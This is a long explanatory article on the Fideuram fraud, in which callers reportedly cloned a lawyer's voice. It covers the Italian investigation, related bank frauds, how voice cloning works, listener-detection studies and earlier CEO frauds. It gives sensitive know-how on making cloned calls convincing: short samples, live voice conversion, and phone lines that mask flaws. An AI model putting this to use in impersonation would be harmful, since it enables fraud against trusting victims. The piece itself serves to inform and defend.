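Barbara Benzi and Alfonso Serritiello are the prosecutors on the Fideuram case, and Eugenio Fusco coordinates their work. The Carabinieri, a military force with police duties, are investigating with them, according to Zazoom's *Indagato un israeliano per la truffa all'ex presidente di banca Fideuram* (2026), which reproduces the opening of an article on the news site Open.

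Italian prosecutors need a judge's approval for measures such as seizures and arrests. Sonia Mancini, who signed the decree, is a *giudice per le indagini preliminari*, a judge who rules on such requests before any trial. To order a preventive seizure, she had to find that the facts, as the prosecutors presented them, would amount to a crime, and that leaving the money where it was could make the harm worse. She did not need strong evidence against a particular person, as she would to order an arrest. The decree is therefore much stronger evidence that someone defrauded Fideuram than that this man took part.

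Because the money was in Portugal, the Portuguese authorities had to carry out Mancini's order. The Milan and Lisbon prosecutors cooperated through Eurojust. Prosecutors from every EU member state have offices at its headquarters in The Hague, so they can agree on what a request must contain before anyone sends it.

### What "under investigation" means

Il Giornale reports that prosecutors have entered the man's name in their register of reported crimes, which makes him an *indagato*, a person under investigation. Prosecutors must add a suspect's name once they have some evidence against that person. The entry starts a time limit on the investigation, and the suspect has the right to a lawyer.

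An *indagato* does not yet face a charge. If the prosecutors think they can win a conviction, they ask for a trial, and the person then becomes an *imputato*, or defendant. Otherwise they ask a judge to close the case. Since a 2022 reform, an entry in the register cannot by itself count against someone in civil or administrative matters, such as a licence application.

For most serious offences, prosecutors have a year from the date of the entry to investigate, with a possible extension. The maximum is two years when they need evidence from abroad, as they do here. The decree named the suspect in May 2026, so they probably have until about mid-2028 at the latest.

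If Reuters' sources are right that none of Fideuram's own executives is under investigation, the prosecutors had apparently not found enough against Molesini or the head of treasury to meet even this low threshold.

### Fraud or computer fraud?

One of Reuters' sources said prosecutors suspect the man of computer fraud. The Open passage on Zazoom instead lists aggravated fraud and impersonation, and Il Fatto Quotidiano also lists aggravated fraud. These are different crimes in Italian law.

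Under Article 640 of the penal code, fraud means tricking a person into a mistake to make an unjust profit at someone's expense. Computer fraud, under Article 640-ter, means making such a profit by altering how a computer system works or by interfering with its data without permission, for example by planting software that redirects a bank's payments. No report describes tampering of this kind at Fideuram.

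Aggravated fraud therefore fits the facts better, and two outlets report it. Reuters' source may have been speaking loosely, since Italians often say *truffa informatica* for any swindle involving phones or computers. Alternatively, the prosecutors may suspect an undisclosed intrusion, or they may have changed the suspected offence as they learned more, which Italian procedure allows.

Impersonation, under Article 494, carries up to a year in prison and covers anyone who deceives others by posing as someone else to gain an advantage. Aggravated fraud usually carries one to five years. These sentences are modest for a theft of €95 million because the penalty depends on how the fraud was done and not directly on the sum.

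### Italy's law on crimes committed with AI

Italy's Law 132 of 2025, its first general law on AI, took effect on 10 October 2025, four months before the fraud. It added an aggravating circumstance that allows a judge to lengthen a sentence by up to a third when the offender's use of an AI system was an "insidious" means of committing the crime, hampered the defence of the victim or the public, or made the consequences worse.

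It is not clear whether the prosecutors have invoked the new circumstance, though a cloned voice that persuades a banker to trust a stranger would be a good example of an insidious means. The reports call the fraud "aggravated" without giving the reason, and Italian law recognizes several. One is serious financial loss to the victim. Another, which Parliament added in 2024, covers fraud committed at a distance with computer or telecommunications tools that help to hide someone's identity.

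The 2024 provision would be much easier to prove, because the prosecutors would need little more than the WhatsApp messages. The AI circumstance requires evidence that software produced the voice. If nobody recorded the call, that evidence might have to come from a suspect's computer or from the company that sold the software. The prosecutors could still add the AI circumstance later if they find that evidence.

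Law 132 also created a separate offence of spreading deepfakes. Anyone who harms a person by passing on, publishing or otherwise spreading that person's AI-falsified image or voice without consent faces one to five years in prison, if the fake could fool people. In this case the victim would be the lawyer, not the bank. It is doubtful that a private phone call to one listener counts as "spreading" a voice, and the courts have had little time to consider such questions.

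### What connects the suspect to the money

The man is an IT worker, according to the Il Fatto Quotidiano article that Zazoom excerpts. Open writes that the decree places him under investigation "together with persons unknown", a standard phrase when prosecutors believe several people committed a crime but can name only some of them. Prosecutors are still looking for the rest of the group, according to il Giornale.

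According to Williams, who gives the most precise account of the evidence, investigators traced at least $4,260 to an account in the suspect's name at Stake.com, an online casino that accepts cryptocurrency. Open writes that he is thought to have received almost €4 million. Corriere makes the weaker claim that a similar sum went to bitcoin wallets that investigators connect to him.

The difference matters greatly for judging his role. A person who knowingly received almost €4 million would very likely belong to the group or have laundered money for it. But 4,260 dollars, about one ten-thousandth of what is missing, could be payment for a small service, such as lending an account. It could also have gone to someone who sold bitcoin or another asset to a stranger without knowing where the money came from.

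Williams's figure is safer to rely on. It comes with a specific destination, and a writer is unlikely to have invented such an odd amount. The words "at least" also allow for a higher total.

Williams notes that the investigators still have to establish whether the man controlled the casino account. Online casinos ask customers for identity documents, but criminals can buy other people's accounts or open new ones with stolen documents. The casino's records of devices, internet addresses and withdrawals might show who used the account. Stake.com operates under a licence from Curaçao, a Caribbean island outside the EU, so the Milan investigators may have to wait for those records.

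The trail to a gambling account in a real person's name could point to a careless fraudster as easily as to a borrowed name. It is also a strange trail for a group able to move tens of millions through several countries to leave, but people who launder money well can be careless with their own share, and police often catch them through small personal purchases.

### A 2018 conviction under the same name

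The suspect's name also appears in a US Department of Justice announcement, according to Williams, whose article includes an image of it. The man in that case was arrested in Israel and extradited to the United States. He pleaded guilty to taking part in a group that posed as business executives, and in 2018 he was sentenced to 43 months. His accomplices persuaded companies' employees to wire money for supposedly confidential deals, including secret takeovers, then quickly moved it to other accounts. The scheme brought in more than $1 million.

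The story about a secret takeover closely resembles the one told to Molesini. The dates don't rule the man out, since even a full 43 months from the end of 2018 would have ended by the middle of 2022. But Williams's only evidence that the two men are the same person is their shared name, which could be a coincidence. The prosecutors could settle this with a date of birth or a passport number.

If it is the same man, the conviction is harder to dismiss as a coincidence, because investigators reportedly reached his name by following money, and few people they might have reached by chance have been convicted of this kind of fraud. The conviction would suggest that he knew others involved in such fraud, but it would not show what he did in February 2026. He could have received money from old associates for other reasons, or an associate could have used his identity. The method is also common,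 so the resemblance between the two schemes is only weak evidence against him. Williams also says that the American case is not proof.

Italian courts can convict on circumstantial evidence only if the pieces are serious, precise and consistent with one another. A small casino deposit and an old conviction would probably not meet that standard. Finding him may also be difficult, since Reuters' source said he lives outside Europe. An Italian court can generally try someone in his absence only if he knows about the trial or has deliberately avoided learning of it.

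### Banca Ifis and the cooperative bank

News of the two other frauds came out on the same day as the Fideuram story. In the larger one, a bank manager approved payments of more than €23.8 million in May 2026, according to BusinessOnline's *Dopo i presidenti di Banca Intesa e Fideuram, altra 2 banche truffate* (2026). She had received emails from an account that seemed to belong to an employee of the bank, and believed she was dealing with a colleague. BusinessOnline's headline wrongly suggests that fraudsters also deceived a chairman of Intesa.

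This differs from the usual CEO fraud because the false sender was apparently not the manager's superior. Staff often send payments to a manager for approval, so a colleague's request could have seemed routine. It is unclear from the reports whether the fraudsters imitated the employee's address or took over the real account. Taking over the account would have let them read earlier emails and copy how the bank's staff wrote to one another, but it would also mean they had broken into a computer system, and nobody has reported a break-in at Fideuram.

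The money moved through Spain, Singapore, Hong Kong and Bahrain. Enrico Pavone is the prosecutor in charge. Another Milan judge, Sara Cipolla, ordered a seizure that blocked part of the money at a bank in Barcelona.

The second fraud cost a smaller bank about €2 million, some of which the authorities traced to Croatia and recovered. Benzi, one of the two prosecutors in the Fideuram case, is also handling this one. BusinessOnline dates both frauds to May, but il Giornale gives that month only for the larger one. Neither outlet describes how the fraudsters deceived the smaller bank.

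La Stampa's headline identifies the victims as Ifis and a "Bcc", short for *banca di credito cooperativo*, a local bank owned by its members. Banca Ifis, based near Venice, mainly lends to businesses and buys overdue loans. Il Fatto Quotidiano also names Ifis as the subject of a separate Milan file. Ifis presumably sent the €23.8 million, since the cooperative is almost certainly the smaller bank. BusinessOnline says that no official source has named the larger bank, so the identification still rests on press reports.

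Reports disagree about how much of the money was recovered. Il Giornale says that the authorities recovered part of it in each case. Zazoom's *Non solo Fideuram* (2026), which reproduces the opening of another Il Fatto Quotidiano article, says that almost all of it has been recovered in both. As with Fideuram, one reporter may have counted frozen money as recovered while another did not. BusinessOnline warns against equating the value of the payments with the value of the funds blocked, and gives no recovery figure for the larger case.

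Il Giornale says voice cloning was central to both frauds, but no outlet says whose voice the fraudsters copied or who heard it. The outlets describe only one deception in any detail, the email to the manager. BusinessOnline notes that not every source reports a cloned voice in every case. The claim that criminals used AI against three Italian banks is therefore much better supported for Fideuram than for the other two.

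### Did the same people do it?

Il Giornale and Il Fatto Quotidiano report that the three investigations remain separate. Il Giornale reports that the other two also have suspects but does not identify them.

The similarities between the three cases do not prove that the same group was behind them. All three victims were banks, the fraudsters posed as people their targets had reason to trust, and money from both of the larger frauds went to Hong Kong. But Hong Kong is a major financial centre that fraudsters of all kinds use. The Fideuram money went mainly there and to Portugal, while the money from the supposed Ifis fraud also passed through Spain, Singapore and Bahrain. Even a shared bank account would not prove that one group was responsible, because professional launderers often work for several groups of fraudsters at once.

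The timing is consistent with either the same group or different criminals. A group that had got away with almost €40 million in February would have had the money and the confidence to try again in May. Other criminals could equally have had the same idea, which was already well known. They are less likely to have copied the Fideuram fraud from the news, because the public did not hear of it until September. For the same reason, the manager who approved the payments in May could not have read about it, though Fideuram may have warned other banks privately.

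## How is a voice cloned, and can a listener tell?

Voice-cloning software converts a recording of someone into a list of numbers that describes how they sound, then uses it to generate new speech in that voice. Most listeners can't reliably tell a clone from the real voice. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), people heard a real recording and a clone of the same speaker, and the typical listener judged them to be the same person 83% of the time. Someone who knows the speaker, as Molesini knew the lawyer, may do better, but the evidence on that is limited and mixed.

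### Learning speech from many people

A cloning system learns to speak from thousands of hours of transcribed recordings of many people. The system repeatedly turns a transcript into sound, and the training process compares that sound with the real recording and adjusts the system to reduce the difference. Different people in the recordings say the same words in different voices, so the system does best if it handles the words and the voice separately. Once it can do that, it can speak any words in a new voice.

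Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, tested fakes from ten families of speech systems. One newer family works much like a chatbot. It represents each short slice of sound by a code from a fixed list, then predicts the next code from the ones before it. Listeners spotted 66% of the fakes from this family, 75% of those from an older one, and 77% of those from another recent design, so newer systems are not always more convincing.

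### Turning a voice into numbers

The list of numbers that describes a voice is called a speaker embedding. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) examined six speaker-recognition models, whose embeddings contained between 192 and 512 numbers. Each model's list is the same length whether the recording lasts five seconds or five minutes. No single number stands for pitch or accent. Developers train the model to produce similar lists for recordings of the same person and dissimilar lists for recordings of different people.

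Researchers usually measure how alike two lists are by their cosine similarity. This is the sum of the products of matching numbers, divided by the product of the two lists' geometric lengths. For two toy voices with only two numbers each, (3, 4) and (4, 3), the sum is 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. The highest possible value is 1, and unrelated voices score near 0. Barrington and colleagues used this measure to find a similar-sounding stranger for each of their 220 speakers, and the pairs averaged about 0.6.

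Clones also make voice-comparison software less accurate. In *Detection of cloned voices in realistic forensic voice comparison scenarios*, an automatic speaker-recognition system had an error rate of 6% when comparing genuine recordings with each other and 20% when comparing them with clones.

An embedding describes a person's sound much better than their behaviour. It captures timbre, the quality that distinguishes two people singing the same note, but it doesn't include a person's favourite phrases, sense of humour or knowledge of last month's meeting, which the caller has to supply. Il Giornale reported that Molesini recognised the lawyer's timbre, the part of a voice that software copies best.

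### Typed words or someone else's speech

Software can use an embedding in two ways. In text-to-speech, someone types a sentence and the software speaks it in the target's voice. In voice conversion, someone says the sentence aloud and the software changes their voice to the target's. *Cortical-striatal brain network distinguishes deepfake from real speaker identity* describes voice conversion as copying the vocal features of a target speaker onto the words of a source speaker.

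Text-to-speech and voice conversion tend to fail in different ways. Text-to-speech must generate the rhythm, stress and hesitations. For the artificial scam calls in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) had to write each "uh" and "um" into the script, because the commercial systems they considered did not add them automatically. With voice conversion, a real person supplies the hesitations and laughter but may also bring the wrong accent, so a fraudster imitating a Milan lawyer this way would need to speak Italian as a Milan lawyer would.

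Text-to-speech can also get accents wrong. *Human perception of audio deepfakes* (San Segundo, López-Jareño and colleagues, 2025) reports that one listener identified a clone because the real man speaks Andalusian Spanish and the copy spoke Castilian. Listeners in that experiment based their answer on a regional accent six times, and were right each time.

### When a few seconds became enough

Cloning a voice used to require hours of clean recordings, because the software learned to speak from that one person alone. A system already trained on thousands of people needs only enough sound to work out what is distinctive about a new voice. Barrington and colleagues made their clones from two short sentences per speaker. Tang and Groh made each clone from a single recording, and the recordings in their study averaged about 12 seconds.

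*The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) repeats a claim that three seconds of audio can give an "85% voice match". The figure is hard to interpret without knowing what was compared, and it doesn't mean that 85% of listeners would be fooled. Longer samples probably still help, because they give the software more examples of how a voice varies.

The main effect was that more people could become targets. Nobody can secretly get hours of studio recordings from a stranger, but almost anyone leaves a few seconds of speech somewhere, and public figures leave far more. Il Post mentions interviews, conferences and company videos as likely sources, and the head of a large law firm's Italian office could easily appear in all three. Tang and Groh cloned 100 public figures' voices using only online interviews and podcasts.

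The recordings used to clone a voice don't have to be good. Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, once cloned the voice of its president, Arne Schönbohm, as a demonstration. According to the technology site Notebookcheck, it used about ten minutes of sound from public videos that the agency described as only medium quality. Schönbohm left the post in 2022, so this was possible at least three years before the Fideuram fraud.

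### Speaking live, over a phone line

A live call is harder to fake than a recording because people typically reply about a fifth of a second after the other person stops speaking, and a listener soon notices if every answer takes a second or more. Voice conversion therefore has to process speech as it arrives. How people pronounce a sound depends partly on the sound that follows, so the software does better if it waits a little, but any wait adds to the delay already on the line.

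Text-to-speech suits live calls less well because even a fast typist needs several seconds to write an answer. A fraudster can prepare lines in advance, but these fail when the victim asks something unexpected. Alternatively, a language model can write the replies. Bhatti and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which an automated caller of this kind got people to reveal sensitive information at substantial rates.

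An automated caller has to handle turn-taking as well as respond quickly. People murmur agreement while the other person is talking, interrupt, and stop when interrupted. The software has to do the same, and to detect whether a silence means that the other person has finished or is only thinking. Someone speaking through voice conversion does all this naturally, so that method is better for a long conversation. A short call to confirm an earlier message is much easier with either method.

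Phone lines also hide flaws in a cloned voice. A traditional call carries only frequencies between about 300 and 3,400 hertz, and much of the energy in an "s" or a breath is above that range. In San Segundo and colleagues' experiment, Spanish listeners gave the speaker's pronunciation of consonants, most often "s", as the reason for 13 of their answers, and 11 of those answers were correct. A traditional phone line would have removed much of that evidence. WhatsApp calls and newer mobile calls carry a wider range, so they hide less. On any line, people expect some distortion and delay, and may blame the connection for a voice that sounds slightly wrong.

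### Can listeners tell?

In a first test by Barrington and colleagues, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips with different words and judged whether the same person was speaking in both, without being told that some clips were artificial. The median listener answered "same person" for 100% of the genuine pairs, 83% of the pairs that combined a real voice with its clone, and 11% of the pairs from two similar-sounding people. In a second test, 300 other listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67% of the real voices and 61% of the clones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

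So a clone can sound slightly artificial and still sound like the right person. The first test is closer to a real fraud, because someone answering the phone wonders who is calling but rarely whether the caller is a machine.

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that listeners did even worse. They played 50 people in Britain 40 human voices and 40 clones, each clone made from about four minutes of speech. The listeners judged 62% of the human voices and 58% of the clones to be human. The researchers also calculated d-prime, which measures how well people can tell two things apart, regardless of which answer they favour. A score of 0 means they can't tell them apart, and a score of 1 corresponds to about 69% correct answers from someone who favours neither answer. The average was 0.10, too close to zero to show any ability.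 In a second experiment, also with 50 listeners, it was 0.13.

The averages in Barrington and colleagues' second test correspond to a d-prime of about 0.7, which is still poor but clearly better. The gap most likely comes from how the two teams prepared their clips. Lavan and colleagues used read sentences and removed breaths and background noise from both the human and the artificial recordings. Barrington and colleagues left such sounds in and included some spontaneous speech. In a follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips, 77% for unscripted ones, and 83% for clips in which the speaker read a question aloud and then answered it.

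Barrington and colleagues therefore suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking with open-ended questions. This is sensible against text-to-speech, but they tested recorded monologues, not conversations. With voice conversion, a real person answers the questions, so the replies may sound spontaneous. The questions might still expose what the caller doesn't know.

Lavan and colleagues also asked listeners how dominant the voices sounded. The clones scored 49 out of 100 and the human voices 44. The difference is small, but it could help someone posing as a senior lawyer.

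Bhatti and colleagues came closest to the content of a real scam. They wrote openings for calls about bank fraud, tax fraud and prizes, and had people and generic AI voices read them. The 22 listeners were right only 37.5% of the time, and were often confident. A score so far below half suggests something odd about the recordings. All the human clips came from two people reading a script with its hesitations written in, so the clips may well have sounded stilted. The experiment was also too small to show much about people in general, and it didn't use clones of particular people.

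Müller and Choong's study is much larger, with 1,768 people making 35,532 judgments in an online game. They correctly identified 71% of fakes, barely down from 73% in a similar game from 2021, although the later game used more modern systems. They correctly identified 64% of real voices, down from 73%. People seem to have become more suspicious of everything they hear, which helps them catch some fakes but also makes them doubt more genuine speakers.

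Practice helps a little. Players in Müller and Choong's game were right 67% of the time in their first five rounds, and those who had played more than 15 rounds were right 71% of the time. Players learned after each clip whether they were correct, feedback that a listener doesn't get on a phone call. Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023) found in *Warning* that hearing examples of fakes beforehand improved listeners' results only slightly. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to artificial speech but didn't improve their answers.

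Most of these figures probably overstate how well people can detect a cloned voice in a real call. The listeners only had to listen, while Molesini also had a supposed takeover to think about.

### Does it help to know the speaker?

There are good reasons to expect that knowing a speaker's voice helps a listener detect a clone. Tang and Groh explain in their review of earlier research that people recognise a familiar voice from long-term memory, whereas they match unfamiliar voices by comparing features of the sound, which is much less accurate. But the same research also shows that people who know a voice are better at accepting that two different-sounding recordings come from the same person. This helps when a friend has a cold, and it might also lead listeners to excuse a clone's flaws.

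The strongest evidence that familiarity with a voice helps listeners detect a clone comes from *Hello, It's Me* (2021). Clones of strangers fooled about half the participants, who either accepted the clone as the same person or weren't sure. Clones of famous speakers fooled 20%. Those clones are now five years old, though, and later experiments are less encouraging.

San Segundo and colleagues played real and cloned voices to 28 Spanish and 26 Japanese listeners, who were right 59% of the time overall. Whether listeners said they knew a celebrity's voice made no significant difference to their accuracy, but the researchers didn't test whether they could recognise the voice, which may have hidden an effect of familiarity. Knowing the language did help in some conditions. Japanese listeners caught fewer than 40% of the Spanish fakes, while Spanish listeners caught 71% of the fakes in Spanish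 interviews. If Molesini took the call in Italian, he had the advantage of knowing the language.

Knowing a voice might even make a fake harder to detect. In CREST's *Synthetic celebs fabricated family protecting against a new breed of cybercrime*, Hope McVean, a doctoral student at Lancaster University, describes a preliminary study of 120 people. Listeners identified 63% of the fakes of Donald Trump but 73% of the fakes of Linus Sebastian, a YouTube presenter with a smaller following. Some listeners apparently judged the speaker's character instead of the sound. One decided a clip was genuine because the man in it was an "idiot". However, the study used only two voices, so the result may just mean that the Trump clones were better.

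A celebrity is a poor stand-in for an acquaintance, since fans know the voice from broadcasts and have never talked with the person. In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, 47 people rated recordings and clones of a friend's voice, and 47 strangers rated the same voices. The friends found the clones less trustworthy than the recordings, or about the same, while the strangers tended to prefer the clones. So people seem to notice something when they know a voice well. But the experiment measured impressions, and a person can find a friend's voice a little less warm than usual without suspecting that it is cloned.

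The experiment most like the Fideuram call is *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), in which people received a simulated scam call in the cloned voice of a relative or friend, from a number they trusted. The study found that the combination was highly persuasive, but it had only 14 participants, in seven pairs. It also can't show how much the voice contributed, because the number was familiar too.

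None of these studies tested listeners on the voice of a professional acquaintance, someone they had heard at a few meetings. Molesini may have known the lawyer much better than that. If he didn't, the results for strangers may be a better guide to his chances of detecting the clone than the results for friends.

### How much should "it sounded like him" count?

An earlier section used invented numbers, under which the lawyer's call multiplied the odds that the deal was real by ten. Tang and Groh's measured rates can replace part of that guess. Their 1,290 listeners judged whether the two recordings in each pair came from the same person. They answered "same" for 69% of pairs with two real recordings of one speaker, 59% of pairs with a real recording and a clone, and 26% of pairs with two different people of the same sex and similar age and accent.

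Suppose that, before hearing the voice, a listener thinks the call is as likely to be real as fake, an assumption chosen to keep the sums simple. The voice then sounds right. If every impostor uses a clone, the chance of this is 0.69 on a real call and 0.59 on a fake one. With even starting odds, the odds that the call is real become 0.69/0.59, or about 1.17 to 1, so the listener's confidence should rise from 50% to 54%.

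| What impostors do | "Same person" on a real call | "Same person" on a fake call | Odds multiply by | Confidence, starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always use their own voice | 69% | 26% | 2.7 | 73% |
| Use a clone half the time | 69% | 42.5% | 1.6 | 62% |
| Always use a clone | 69% | 59% | 1.2 | 54% |

Recognising a voice was always weaker evidence than it seemed, and it loses most of its remaining value once impostors can be expected to use clones. Starting from a different level of confidence doesn't change this. A listener who is 90% sure that the call is real should be only about 91% sure after recognising the voice. A voice that sounds wrong doesn't prove much either, because listeners also answered "different" for 31% of the genuine pairs. If any impostor would be using a clone, a wrong-sounding voice should lower a listener's confidence from 50% to only about 43%.

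Treated as rates, Barrington and colleagues' medians give nearly the same result for clones as Tang and Groh's study, with 100% and 83% multiplying the odds by 1.2. The result is very different for an impostor without a clone, where 100% and 11% multiply the odds by nine. Barrington and colleagues' speakers made all their recordings for the same project, whereas Tang and Groh compared different interviews, in which the same person can sound quite different. A phone call to someone who last heard the voice weeks ago is more like Tang and Groh's comparison.

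These figures come mostly from people who didn't know the speaker, so they may be too pessimistic for Molesini. The 20% from *Hello, It's Me* gives a more generous estimate. If he would always have recognised the real lawyer, and a clone would have fooled him one time in five, hearing the voice should have multiplied the odds that the caller was real by five. That would have raised his confidence from 50% to 83%, and one in six of the calls that passed this test would still be fake.

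## Was a cloned voice used, and did the fraud need one?

A cloned voice is the most likely explanation for the false lawyer's call, but nobody has published proof. The claim comes from unnamed sources, and no report mentions a recording, a forensic test or a statement by prosecutors about how the fraudsters made the voice. The fraud probably didn't need a clone, since other fraudsters had taken similar sums years earlier using forged emails and ordinary human voices.

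### The claim that it was AI

The most direct account comes from Reuters, whose two sources said the callers used AI to replicate the lawyer's voice. Reuters doesn't explain how the sources knew this. They may have read an expert's analysis, or only heard about the call from a colleague.

Il Giornale writes that the voice was artificial, *come poi si sarebbe scoperto*. The Italian conditional here can mean either "as would later be discovered" or "as was reportedly discovered later". Either way, the newspaper doesn't identify who discovered it or how. The next day il Giornale wrote that the fraudsters had reproduced the voice "to perfection". Only Molesini is reported to have heard it, so "to perfection" may mean only that it convinced him.

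According to Sky TG24, which relays Corriere, the voice seemed credible to Molesini because AI had replicated it. But Molesini could only testify that he thought he recognised the voice, since he couldn't know what had produced it. If the investigators had his testimony and knew that the real lawyer hadn't called, they could have sensibly inferred that the fraudsters used a clone, but that would be much weaker evidence than an analysis of the sound.

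Nothing else in the public record settles whether a cloned voice was used. The Italian press lists the offences as aggravated fraud and impersonation, neither of which requires AI. The suspect reportedly works in IT, but cloning a voice takes so little technical skill that his job is almost no evidence either way. Sky TG24 warns that the name under investigation may belong to an invented identity.

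Some headlines probably attribute the cloned voice to the wrong man. Il Fatto Quotidiano's *Truffa Fideuram con l'IA* (2026), another headline for the article that Zazoom excerpts, refers to a fake voice of Messina. The article's summary for search engines mentions "cloned voices" in the plural, but this may be a loose description of the technique. Reuters opens by saying that the fraudsters used AI to impersonate "senior executives", but the only AI imitation it goes on to describe is of the lawyer's voice.

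### The decree

The decree would be the best confirmation of a cloned voice, but it isn't clear that it mentions one. Williams retells the decree step by step and doesn't mention AI when describing the false lawyer's part. The Il Fatto Quotidiano excerpt on Zazoom mentions an AI voice but doesn't attribute that detail to the decree.

Williams's account gives some reason to doubt that the decree discusses a cloned voice at any length. He mentions details as small as the law firm's headed paper, and a writer promising readers what they "don't know" about the fraud would have good reason to mention a cloned voice when the lawyer appears. The judge may still have mentioned one briefly, and Williams or the writer he drew on may have left it out.

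Even if the decree didn't mention AI, that would be only weak evidence against a clone. Judge Mancini was ruling only on a seizure. A man who falsely claims to be a lawyer commits the same basic fraud whether he uses his own voice or a copied one, so she didn't need to decide which he used.

### A clone, a recording or a mimic?

Several methods could have produced a voice that Molesini accepted, and each would have left different evidence.

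| Method | What the call would probably have been like | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| A person speaking through voice-conversion software | A normal conversation, including answers to unexpected questions | The software on a suspect's computer, or a recording with the lawyer's timbre but someone else's accent |
| Typed or AI-written replies, spoken by a clone | Pauses before some answers, or replies that didn't quite fit | Saved scripts, or an account with a speech company |
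| Clips made in advance | A short call in which the caller did most of the talking | Audio files, and phone records showing a very brief call |
| A person using his own voice, perhaps with some mimicry | A normal conversation in a voice that was only roughly right | A recording with no signs of synthesis, or testimony from an accomplice |

Molesini's account could rule out some of these methods. If he and the caller chatted about people they both knew, prepared clips are very unlikely. If the caller only confirmed the deal and promised to send documents, any of them would have worked. None of the reports includes the length of the call or what the two men discussed.

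A recording of the call would help most, but there may not be one. Phone companies don't normally record calls. WhatsApp encrypts its calls so that only the participants can hear them, so it could not supply a recording either. Molesini had no reason to record a call he thought was genuine. The fraudsters might have kept test recordings, and if they used a commercial cloning service, it might still have the voice sample they uploaded. But investigators would need to know which service to ask, and fraudsters who ran free software on their own computer would leave no such record.

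Without a recording, the best evidence for a clone is that Molesini recognised the voice. The experiments in the previous section give a rough idea of how much weight this deserves. A listener is 2.3 times as likely to be fooled by a clone as by an impostor's own voice on Tang and Groh's figures, and 7.5 times as likely on Barrington and colleagues'. Someone who initially thought a clone and an impostor's own voice equally likely should therefore be between 69% and 88% confident that it was a clone.

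The true figure could be higher or lower. Molesini knew the lawyer, which should have made an ordinary impostor easier to catch. But he was expecting a lawyer to be involved, and the caller gave a name he knew. People are more likely to think they hear a voice they expect, and none of those experiments measured this effect. A skilled mimic would also do better than a random stranger, though few people can imitate a business lawyer who isn't famous.

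Starting from equal odds that the voice was cloned is probably too cautious for 2026. Il Post points out that cloning a public figure's voice isn't very difficult. The fraudsters had forged a power of attorney and prepared companies in two countries to receive the money, so they are unlikely to have skipped such an easy step, especially as they were impersonating someone their victim knew. A clone is the best guess for this reason, more than because of anything the newspapers report about the call itself.

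### Frauds of this size without AI

In January 2016 the Belgian bank Crelan announced that an internal audit had uncovered a loss of more than €70 million to fraudsters operating from abroad. Crelan said little about the method, but the Belgian press identified it as a CEO fraud. Lists of such cases often give the loss as 75.8 million, the same sum in dollars.

Crelan's €70 million loss is the most useful comparison because Crelan is also a bank. Fideuram sent €95 million but is missing only about €39.5 million, a little over half of Crelan's loss. In 2026 money, Crelan's loss would be roughly €90 million, close to the total Fideuram sent. Software that could copy a stranger's voice from a short recording was not available to criminals at the time of the Crelan fraud.

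Leoni, a German maker of cables and wiring for cars, disclosed a loss of about €40 million in August 2016. It said the fraudsters had used forged documents, false identities and electronic communications, but had not broken into its computer systems. According to Romanian press reports, they emailed the finance chief of a Leoni factory in Romania, posing as senior managers in Germany. Leoni lost almost the same amount that Fideuram is missing, apparently without anyone having to imitate a voice.

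The fraud that most resembles Fideuram's took place in November 2018 at the Indian subsidiary of Maire Tecnimont, a Milan engineering group. The Economic Times, an Indian newspaper, reported it in January 2019. Someone emailed the head of the subsidiary about a secret acquisition in China, using an address much like the group chief executive's. The fraudsters then held conference calls in which different people played the chief executive, other senior managers and a Swiss lawyer. They said the money for the acquisition could not come from Italy for regulatory reasons. The subsidiary sent three payments to Hong Kong within a week.

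The Indian case and the Fideuram fraud more than seven years later both involved a story about a confidential takeover, a lawyer, and an excuse for using a subsidiary's money. No report of the Indian case mentions cloned voices. People seem to have acted the parts, and the head of a subsidiary thousands of miles away may not have known the real voices well.

The loss in India was smaller than Italian accounts suggest. Il Giornale gives it as 18 million in a list of Italian losses, so readers will naturally assume euros. The three payments of $5.6 million, $9.4 million and $3.6 million totalled $18.6 million, or about €16 million at the time. Il Giornale also lists a theft of 5.5 million from the gambling company Sisal but doesn't describe how it happened.

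Fraudsters have also succeeded without using a voice, real or cloned. In March 2018 the Dutch branch of the cinema chain Pathé sent fraudsters more than €19 million after its managing director received emails about a confidential acquisition in Dubai that seemed to come from the head of the French parent company. A later court judgment in a dispute over the finance director's dismissal quotes the emails. The managing director and the finance director paid even though they had discussed how odd the first request was.

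Fake lawyers were common too. In June 2016 the FBI warned companies about people who telephoned or emailed, posing as lawyers handling confidential or urgent business. In December 2021 fraudsters posing as lawyers persuaded a Paris property developer to send €38 million abroad within days, according to Europol. Voice-cloning software existed by then, but Europol's account doesn't mention it.

### The false Le Drian

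From 2015, a French gang impersonated Jean-Yves Le Drian, then France's defence minister, without using AI. Its members asked wealthy people and organisations for money to free hostages, saying the French government could not be seen to pay a ransom. They usually began by phone. For some targets they also arranged a video call, in which a man in a silicone mask sat in a room made to look like a minister's office. These video calls were short and the picture was poor, which helped to hide the mask.

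The gang obtained about €55 million, most of it from the Turkish businessman İnan Kıraç. Some press accounts before the trial put the total as high as €80 million. In March 2020 a Paris court sentenced the two main defendants, Gilbert Chikli and Anthony Lasarevitsch, to 11 and 7 years in prison. Chikli had already been convicted in 2015 of defrauding companies by telephone in the mid-2000s.

The case shows that a human impersonator can obtain tens of millions of euros, but according to reports of the trial, the gang approached about 150 targets and only a few paid. Some of the others knew Le Drian or had staff who could contact his office. A minister's voice is also well known in France, so the fraudsters did better with foreigners, who were less likely to notice a poor imitation.

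### Would Fideuram have paid without the voice?

These earlier cases prove that a fraud of this kind can work without AI, but this one may still have depended on a cloned voice. Successful frauds make the news, and nobody knows how many similar attempts failed because the victim asked to speak to someone and heard the wrong voice.

The fraudsters needed the cooperation of both Molesini and the head of treasury, but as far as the reports show, only Molesini heard the false lawyer, whose voice may have been cloned. This is the best reason to think Fideuram would have paid without a clone. Molesini had also apparently taken the first message seriously before any lawyer contacted him, and forged documents later strengthened his belief.

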